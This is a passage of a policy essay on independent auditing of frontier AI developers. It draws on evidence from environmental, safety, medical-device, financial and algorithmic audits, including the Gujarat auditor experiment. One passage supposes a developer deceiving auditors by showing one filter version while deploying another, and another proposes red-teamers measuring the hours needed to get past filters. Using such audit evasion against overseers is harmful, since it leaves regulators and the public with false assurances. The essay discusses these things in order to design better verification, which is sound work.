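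None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin points out that Becerra's statement left out the cap on AI that does AI research. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective as soon as the governor signs it. Wiblin also expects developers to challenge parts of any law in court, on grounds including free speech and California's right to regulate beyond its borders.

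### Staff, speed and concentrated power

The usual objection to state supervision is that governments know too little about AI to do it well. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, accepts that companies have much of the relevant expertise and supports letting them design their own safety practices while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It argues that if governments write rules too early, they may lock in bad policies, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

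Hiring would be slow as well. California would need people to write standards, license IVOs and read their findings, and it would compete for them with developers and the IVOs. Staff also move between government and industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's emergency services office and another has joined Anthropic.

The European experience partly supports the complaint about speed. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reported on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their first incidents before making them public. More than three months later, the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, though, and it has to prepare decisions that can survive in court. But an emergency could be over long before a procedure like this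 produced an order, which is why California's panel wants shutdown orders to take effect before a judge reviews them.

That solution strengthens another objection. A single office that sets the standards, judges the evidence and can shut down a model has a lot of power over an industry, and its mistakes affect every developer at once. It could also come under political pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal investigations might worsen that dispute. Newsom, who promoted the shutdown power, is likely to run for president.

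Andrew Freedman of Fathom cites this danger as a reason for IVOs. He would have them establish the facts about a model and leave the coercive decisions to politicians, so that neither side could distort the facts to suit a decision. Scholl replies that the facts about vaccines are clear and have become political anyway. He is right that no institution can keep a subject out of politics. Still, it's easier to notice officials ignoring a test result if someone outside their office produced it, so separating the two roles has some value even if it's imperfect.

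A dedicated regulator would concentrate power further. A proposed California ballot measure would create an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Independence from the governor could protect the commission from short-term political pressure, but it would also make the commission harder for voters to control.

### Private work under public supervision

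The objections about staff and speed are strongest for testing, which requires scarce specialists and changes with every new model. They are weaker for legal powers that only a government has, such as ordering a company to answer questions or revoking its licence. Using those powers requires some technical judgement, but not a staff large enough to test every model.

Many people on both sides therefore favour a similar division of labour, in which private specialists do most of the testing and a public body makes sure they do it properly. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. California's panel would license private verifiers and read all their findings. The Carnegie report would leave the design of safety measures to companies and have public bodies check the results. Anthropic has welcomed the Californian report for advancing the discussion of independent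 evaluation, though it did not endorse every proposal.

There is still disagreement about who should choose the verifier. California's panel proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. The panel evidently expects developers to keep paying for their own audits, so it would help if the state chose the auditors, but the panel only asks the state to consider doing so.

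## Whether certification changes what firms do

All these proposals assume that developers would act differently if outsiders checked them. AI developers have held certificates too briefly for anyone to test that, but researchers have compared thousands of certified factories with uncertified ones.

A difference between certified and uncertified firms does not by itself show that certification changed what firms do. Suppose certified electroplating plants exceed their discharge limits on 10 days a year, and uncertified plants on 20. Certification may have halved the number of days over the limit, which economists call a treatment effect. Alternatively, plants that already had clean records may have applied for certificates because they had little left to fix, in which case the certificate changed nothing. Economists call this a selection effect.

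Certified plants may be cleaner because certification improved them or because cleaner plants were more likely to seek it. The difference may not matter to a carmaker choosing a supplier, since the certified plant is cleaner either way. But it should matter a great deal to a government that wants to make certification compulsory, because the rule would also cover plants whose owners never wanted a certificate.

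### Separating selection from effect

One remedy is matching, in which researchers pair each certified plant with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record. Matching can only account for recorded differences, so it would miss the effect of a conscientious new manager who both cleans up the plant and applies for the certificate.

Comparing how much each group changed over time removes differences between the groups that stay constant. Suppose the certified plants had exceeded their limits on 12 days a year before they applied, and the uncertified plants on 21. The certified plants then improved by two days and the uncertified plants by one. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between those changes, which is one day, rather than the ten-day gap between the groups afterward. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would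 otherwise have changed by the same amount. A plant that applies just after a terrible year violates this assumption, because its record would probably have improved anyway.

An instrument is a factor that makes some plants more likely to get certified but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, if a carmaker required all its suppliers to get certified, including reluctant ones, researchers could see whether those suppliers polluted less afterwards. They would have to assume that the carmaker didn't also press its suppliers to cut pollution in other ways.

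### Pollution and compliance under ISO 14001

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American plants that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. By the end of 2001, 151 of them had ISO 14001 certificates. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as out of compliance, a fairly serious status that usually follows a warning and several further steps.

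Their model first estimates which plants seek a certificate, using facts such as size, emissions, inspections and compliance in 1995 and 1996. It then estimates later compliance, correcting for that choice. Certified plants spent about 7 percentage points less time out of compliance, or about 25 fewer days a year, than the model predicts they would have without the certificate.

Before the correction, the gap was only about four days a year, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified plants 12.5 percent. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the correction, which rests on an inference that the plants that certified had hidden problems and would have done worse without certification. Even the smaller gap is uncertain, because the paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample. That average should be close to 12.5 percent, since 96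 percent of the plants were uncertified.

Potoski and Prakash used emissions as their instrumental variable. They assume that a plant's emissions affect whether it seeks a certificate but don't directly affect whether it complies with the law, since American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping instead of quantities. This is plausible, but a plant that emits more may also have more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to break. They report that the result holds without this assumption, but the model then relies on an assumption about the statistical distribution of the factors they couldn't measure.

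Plants with middling records of legal compliance were the most likely to seek a certificate, while those that had always complied and those that never had were the least likely. So selection doesn't always make certification look more effective than it is.

In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), the same two researchers found that, among more than 3,000 plants, certified ones reduced their pollution emissions more than uncertified ones, after similar corrections for past records and the decision to certify.

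In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, however, Nemati, Zheng and Hu list several studies that found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, including King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005). King, Lenox and Terlaak saw the certificate mainly as a way to show distant buyers that a plant has a management system, which those buyers can't easily check. A certificate can do that well without indicating how much the plant pollutes.

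Dahlström and colleagues (2003) found that industrial sites in England and Wales with certified systems had better management procedures, but they found no clear evidence that these sites had fewer pollution incidents or breaches. One would expect this if a process standard improved management procedures but not environmental performance.

Studies may disagree partly because they average over very different plants. Nemati and colleagues suggest that heavy polluters may certify to ease public pressure and attract fewer inspections, so that certification does little to reduce their emissions or is even associated with higher ones. A meta-analysis of ISO 14001 and EMAS by Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues (2020) found a positive link with environmental performance overall. Pooling studies reduces the role of chance, but it can't remove selection bias from studies that didn't address it.

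### Injuries at work

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with those that didn't. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. A large effect would have been surprising, since ISO 9001 isn't about safety.

The appendix shows how hard it is to match companies well. Injury costs at the adopters had risen by about 25 percent in the years before adoption, while those at the matched companies had fallen by about 4 percent. Some of the adopters' later improvement could therefore be a return to normal after unusually bad years, although another measure shows a smaller gap that could be due to chance.

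Adopters were also far less likely to go out of business, with a risk of closing about 95 percent below that of the matched companies in one of Levine and Toffel's estimates. Certification alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Companies that expect to close soon probably don't pay for certificates, and researchers can't observe what managers expect. Levine and Toffel found that payment records and credit ratings were similar in both groups, so the cause of the difference doesn't show up in ordinary financial data.

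The best evidence for certification comes from a safety standard, OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' private records with injury data from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases leading to job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

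They also found strong selection, with safer sites more likely to certify. In an earlier version of the study, each additional injury or illness case at a site was associated with 21 percent lower odds that the site would certify within two years, according to LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a podcast from a certification company. The guest, Martin Cottam, chaired ISO's committee on workplace safety, so he had an interest in the result, but he was open about its limits. Two smaller Spanish studies had found the opposite, that more accident-prone firms sought certificates. The estimate for the most severe injuries was imprecise, and nobody knows which changes at the certified sites prevented the injuries.

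The study is unusually large, with data from about 1,300 certifications by ten certifiers. The Bureau's survey is compulsory for employers who receive it, and it covers individual sites, which matters because a company may certify one factory and not another. Employers still count their own injuries, so certification could also affect the figures by changing how carefully they keep records.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found that safety improved after certification at 211 listed American manufacturers. The gains were larger in complex operations where a fault in one step quickly affects the next. If that holds elsewhere, it is mildly encouraging for AI, where a small change to a model or filter can affect many products at once.

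### Adding auditors to Responsible Care

The American chemical industry offers a rare chance to study the effect of outside auditors separately from that of the management system they check. Its trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, started the Responsible Care programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes of practice, but for the first 17 years none needed a third-party certificate.

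King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies and found no evidence that the programme had reduced its members' pollution. Members tended to pollute more than the rest of the industry. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can take advantage of it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A careless company can therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

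Members had promised to make their environmental and safety policies public, but they often did not keep that promise. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an environmental group, phoned 192 facilities with nine questions about those policies, and only about one in ten answered them all. In 1996 the association introduced peer review, in which people from other companies looked at a member's processes. When the research group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to give the information.

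This evidence mostly concerns a pledge that no outside auditor checked, though it is often used against certification. The industry made the same point in its reply to its critics. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced its old codes with a modern management system and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, members also had to obtain third-party certificates for the whole management system and renew them every three years.

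In the conference paper *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) tested whether the new auditors reduced accidents. Using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, they compared changes at members' plants with changes at similar plants outside the programme, taking account of earlier safety inspections and penalties. Certification had no statistically significant effect on total work accidents, accidents involving breaches of safety codes, or deaths. A small effect could have gone undetected, because accidents are fairly rare and vary a lot from year to year.

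The auditors may have affected pollution differently. Li and colleagues cite a separate study that found larger reductions in pollution at members' plants after the auditors arrived. They argue that chemical companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents, which injure their own workers and destroy their own equipment, so the auditors had less to add. Much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If they are right, auditors matter most where a company doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes, which would include most of the disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

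The result also seems to conflict with the 20 percent fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001, perhaps because the two studies measure different changes. A site that adopted OHSAS 18001 may have gained a new safety system and an auditor at the same time. Responsible Care plants already had a safety programme in 2005, so certification added only the auditor. Large AI developers are closer to the Responsible Care plants, because they already have safety frameworks. A certificate that only confirms what they do now may change less than the OHSAS figures suggest.

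### Certificates that leave practice unchanged

Organisational researchers call it decoupling when a firm holds a certificate but its daily practice hasn't changed. Boiral (2007) described something similar, which he called ceremonial use, in case studies of ISO 14001 in Canadian organisations. People often treated the standard as paperwork for the auditors, with little connection to their daily work, and put some of their effort into looking rational to outsiders.

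Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared American facilities certified to ISO 14001 and found that those that had implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. All of them had the same certificate, so a buyer could not have told them apart by the certificate alone.

This helps explain the inconsistent results for ISO 14001. If a third of certified plants change a great deal and the rest barely change, the average change will be small and will vary with the mix of plants in each sample. This also suggests that regulators would do better to ask how auditors can spot the plants that aren't trying than to ask whether certification works, which is too broad a question.

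### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. European law required manufacturers of such implants to have their quality systems assessed by a notified body, a private firm that a government authorises to check medical devices. The German firm TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from TÜV NORD) assessed PIP's system from 1997.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that his staff hid the evidence when the auditors came. Inspectors from the French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide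 had PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test the implants or read the company's business records. But once a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June.

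Later rulings were harder on certifiers. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages for careless work. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The European ruling is the most worrying part for anyone who relies on certificates, because it meant an auditor could do everything the law generally required and still certify a fraud. Those duties concerned the quality system, and PIP's documents looked fine. The European Union has since adopted a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires auditors to test samples and to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years.

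An AI developer could deceive an auditor in much the same way, by showing the auditor one version of a filter and giving customers another. Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one is equivalent to testing the silicone, and Brundage and colleagues place this check at AAL-2.

### When a certificate is informative

PIP was an extreme case, and most firms with weak management systems aren't committing fraud. But auditors who only read documents and make visits the firm has prepared for have trouble telling a sound firm from a fraudulent or lazy one. A buyer learns more from a certificate when the auditor can choose what to sample, arrive without notice and test the product.

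It also helps if someone else measures the result. American regulators already recorded which plants in Potoski and Prakash's study were breaking clean-air rules, so a manager who neglected the management system risked trouble with the state as well as the certifier. Plants that were inspected more often were also more likely to certify. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if government regulation were weaker, and Short and Toffel (2010) found that American plants better kept their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them closely. A frontier developer has no equivalent of an emissions permit for most of the dangers in its safety framework. The favourable findings may therefore not apply to developers in places without strong laws.

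The effect of certification also depends on why a firm seeks it. A company that wants fewer injuries can use the system to find out why they happen, while one that needs a certificate to keep a customer mostly needs the paperwork. Making certification a condition of sale or a legal requirement would bring in more companies that mainly want the certificate. The effect that researchers measured among volunteers is therefore a poor guide to what a mandate would achieve. A mandate's effect could be smaller because reluctant firms do the minimum, or larger because they have more to fix.

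### A study of AI developers

Comparing certified AI developers with uncertified ones would tell us very little. There are only a handful of large developers, and they differ in almost everything, including how much they cared about safety before certification. Researchers would learn more from comparing teams within the same developer.

Several developers could bring their product teams into the scope of ISO/IEC 42001 in random order over two years. Some teams would first get only the written procedures and internal checks. Others would get those and an outside auditor, and the rest would carry on as before until their turn came. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the management system from the effect of the auditor. Random order would prevent selection bias, because the most careful teams couldn't volunteer first. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state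 of Gujarat showed that parts of an audit system can be randomised in practice.

The outcomes would have to be measured by people who don't know which teams have been audited. They could check whether a team ran every required test before each update, and whether it tested the version that customers received. Outside attackers could measure how many hours they need to get past each team's filters. Incident counts would be a worse measure, since an audited team might report more incidents only by looking harder for them.

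The sample size needed to study routine work is manageable. Suppose teams skip a required test on 20 percent of updates, and audits cut this to 10 percent. Researchers would need about 200 updates in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if a few teams account for most of the skipped tests. Shared staff and filters are a bigger problem. If an audited team improves a filter that everyone uses, the other teams improve as well, and the study will underestimate the effect of auditing.

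Such a study could not cover decisions to release new frontier models, which the whole company makes perhaps a few times a year. To study these, researchers would need access to records from before and after the auditors arrived, including records of releases the company delayed or cancelled. They would have to judge case by case whether the auditors' findings changed the outcome or the company had already decided.

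## Whether auditors paid by the audited company report truthfully

Even a careful audit does little good if the auditor doesn't report what they found. Most factories and AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose a client.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an audit firm charges a chemical plant $100,000 a year and spends $60,000 on the work, which leaves a profit of $40,000. This year it finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, the plant has a 50 percent chance of switching to another firm. If the plant doesn't switch, it will stay for five more years. Reporting the fault therefore costs the firm an average of 0.5 × 5 × $40,000, or $100,000, in lost profit.

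Suppose that if the firm hides the fault, there is a 5 percent chance someone finds out later, which would cost the firm $1 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The expected cost of hiding the fault is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000, so the firm does better by hiding it.

In general, an auditor profits from hiding a fault when *q* × *n* × *π* is greater than *p* × *C*. Here *q* is the chance that an honest report loses the client, *n* is the number of years at stake, *π* is the yearly profit, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *C* is the cost of getting caught. The table changes one of these at a time.

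| Change | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of hiding the fault | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $50,000 | Hiding |
| The plant must change auditors after one more year | $20,000 | $50,000 | Honesty |
| A regulator assigns and pays the auditor | $0 | $50,000 | Honesty |
| Repeat tests raise the chance of getting caught to 20 percent | $100,000 | $200,000 | Honesty |
| The cost of getting caught falls to $100,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 | Hiding |

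An assigned auditor loses no money by reporting honestly, but could still skip the tests and invent the results, saving $60,000 at an expected cost of $50,000. The plant could also offer a bribe. If the fault would cost $120,000 to fix, paying the auditor $80,000 to ignore it would leave both better off. Repeat tests would deter both kinds of cheating by raising the auditor's expected cost to $200,000, which is more than the auditor could gain from skipping the work and taking the largest bribe the plant would pay.

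Few auditors deliberately make these calculations. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are closely involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try, because they sincerely give the client the benefit of the doubt. If that were the whole problem, changing how auditors are paid might not help much.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors report truthfully when the audited company pays them, using plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire outside auditors. The auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution in its wastewater and chimneys, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

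The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

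The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants near the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they and the regulator changed the audit system at these plants in four ways:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment:** auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund, whatever they reported.
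- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings.
- **Accuracy bonuses:** in the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

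The old system was as unreliable as people had said. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), with 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

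The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some cheating or carelessness remained, since auditors still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest firms. It also suggests that better incentives can overcome much of any unconscious bias auditors have.

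Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were still over the limits.

Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, which gave the worst polluters the most to lose from a truthful audit. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or had the plant's electricity cut off over 70 percent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

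The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

### Why the package matters

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because the plants in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor who was paid more could simply keep the extra money. With back-checks but no assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the tests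 would have a reason to skip them.

Some evidence suggests that the bonuses helped. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. But in the second year, no group of plants had the other changes without the bonuses, so something else could have caused the jump.

A government that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80 percent reduction in false reports, so Gujarat should be cited with caution in support of any single reform. Central payment is usually the easiest part to adopt, while back-checks need skilled people and access to the site. The full package in Gujarat cost about $1,300 extra per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran for longer than two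 years.

### What factory auditors write down

Clothing brands and other buyers often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, but these audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Within weeks, the building burned and hundreds of workers died. Locked emergency exits had kept some of them from getting out.

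*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, which controls for lasting differences between factories.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
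|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8 percent fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6 percent more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | About 7 percent more |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
| The team had a more experienced member | More, but each extra year added less |
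| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The auditors arrived unannounced | No clear difference |

The results for training and experience suggest that auditors miss some faults because they don't know where to look, a problem that better incentives alone wouldn't fix. The study can't explain why women recorded more violations. They may search more thoroughly, follow the rules more strictly, or hear more from workers, who in these factories are mostly women.

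The study also had no back-checks, so it measures what auditors wrote down, not what was true. A team that recorded more violations may have found more real dangers or cited more trivial ones. The auditing company assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes the comparisons fairly convincing but weaker than a randomized experiment.

The 8 percent difference associated with who paid is small compared with the Gujarat result. The two figures measure different things, but the buyer's role may also explain part of the gap. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay and which factories to audit, so a factory that paid probably had little chance to choose a lenient auditor. If so, a developer's power to choose its evaluator may be a bigger problem than the fee it pays.

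### Enron and the credit rating agencies

The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for it. Andersen's clients then left, and the firm collapsed too. The risk of losing the firm had not been enough to prevent the audit failure, perhaps because the people handling the Enron account thought they were unlikely to be caught.

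Regulators may also hesitate to destroy another large accounting firm. Scholl argues that governments have deliberately avoided doing so because so few are left. He notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000.

Before the 2008 crash, banks could shop around among credit rating agencies for good ratings on bundles of loans. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Another compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

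The reforms that followed left part of the conflict of interest in place. After Enron, three former heads of the American securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress didn't require this, but it created a board to oversee, investigate and fine the auditors of listed companies. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to demand payment upfront, so a bank could no longer withhold the fee over a bad rating, though it could still choose a different agency next time.

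### Legally required audits of algorithms

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. The fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

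Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Auditors gave negative verdicts on some duties, so being paid by the platforms did not guarantee a clean report. On other duties they issued disclaimers, which give no verdict, including in some cases where the European Commission was already investigating. A disclaimer is better than an unsupported pass, but it leaves the public not knowing whether the platform complied.

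In December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act for its misleading verification badges, its poor archive of advertisements and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers who wanted data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, before any of the audits were published, so the audits can't have prompted the case. The fine is also weak evidence about whether auditors are generally truthful. Someone would have to repeat a sample of their work to find out, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

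New York City's Local Law 144 had a more basic problem: few employers seemed to publish audits at all. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The audit compares how people of different sexes and races fare, but the law doesn't require the employer to act on a bad result.

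The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023. That September, Fleischer-Black found published results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, and outsiders can't tell which. By November 2024, another group of researchers had collected 116 audits.

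The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

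An employer with a biased tool was therefore probably safer publishing nothing than publishing an unfavorable audit, even though fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Those steps would help DCWP find employers that should have had an audit, but wouldn't show whether the published audits are accurate.

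### Evaluators who need to be let back in

An AI evaluator can depend on a developer even if it charges no fee. It needs access to unreleased models to do its research, recruit good staff and show donors that its work matters. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them could lose a large part of its work. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators about "soft pressure", explaining that evaluators want the developers "to continue to work with us", CalMatters reports.

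Little deters an evaluator from being lenient. Few outsiders can repeat its tests on an unreleased model, so a lenient judgement is unlikely to come to light. Even if it did, the evaluator might face no legal penalty, since the Illinois audit law penalises only developers. Soft pressure could influence small decisions, such as whether to describe a result as worrying or whether to ask a third time for a missing document. Saurous and the evaluators who spoke to Bauer-Kahan describe this pressure, but neither account includes an example of a finding changed because of it.

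Reputation, however, gives auditors a reason to report truthfully. METR would be of little use to Anthropic if nobody believed its reports, and a well-known evaluator has more to lose from a scandal than one of Gujarat's small audit firms. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better reasons to be careful in a market with few competitors, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

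### Reducing the dependence

Like the central payment in Gujarat, the pooled fund that Siegel-Singh proposes would have to cover the full cost of the work. Even then, it would not protect an evaluator's access to a developer.

Having a regulator assign the evaluators, which California's panel has asked the state to consider, would do more. The assigned evaluators would also need a legal right of access, because a developer could otherwise severely restrict what an unwelcome evaluator sees. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex work such as financial auditing, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books, and a frontier developer is at least as complicated.

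More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have proposed a voluntary alternative. According to Jefferson Public Radio, their open letter asks developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as their own safety staff, and leave the groups full editorial control. A developer that shut out one critic would still be evaluated by the others, and readers could compare their reports. But there are so few qualified evaluators that it may be hard to find several groups for every developer.

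The evidence for rotating auditors is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, presumably because an auditor who left one plant still needed another to hire them. Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, but they found a difference of only 4 percent for returning auditors. Audit quality could fall by more than that if an experienced team left all at once, so it would make sense for a developer to have one or two people replaced at a time.

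Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. California's AB 1405 requires a waiting period in only one direction. Neither approach would stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

The proposal closest to Gujarat's back-checks is an "auditor of auditors". Brundage and colleagues would model it on the American board that oversees accountants. It would be a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. If it only reviewed auditors' procedures and qualifications, it would resemble Gujarat's old certification system. To raise the chance of catching a false report, it would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

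Tests should in one respect be easier to repeat for AI than for pollution, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, while a factory's discharge can change in the ten days between the audit and the back-check. A second team could run a random fifth of the tests on that copy, with the same settings, and compare the results. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but it would be less useful for checking a judgement, such as whether managers put pressure on the safety staff.

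Accuracy bonuses would be riskier in AI audits. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the pollution directly, so an auditor who matched their readings was probably right. Two AI evaluators who use similar tests might both miss the same dangerous ability, and a bonus for agreement would then reward them for the mistake.

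## Whether frontier AI safety can be audited yet

Even an honest auditor can report only what they can find out, and most dangers of frontier AI are much harder to measure than dust emissions from a chimney. It therefore matters a great deal whether the auditor is trying to establish that the developer followed its own process, that the process is adequate, or that the system is safe.

A developer can follow its safety process faithfully even if the process is inadequate. Its staff might run every required test, but the tests might be too easy to expose a dangerous model. The model might still turn out to be harmless, but only by luck. At present, auditors can establish fairly well whether a developer followed its process, and can partly judge whether the process is adequate. They can't show that a frontier system is safe, only that particular tests found no danger.

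### One commitment and three auditors

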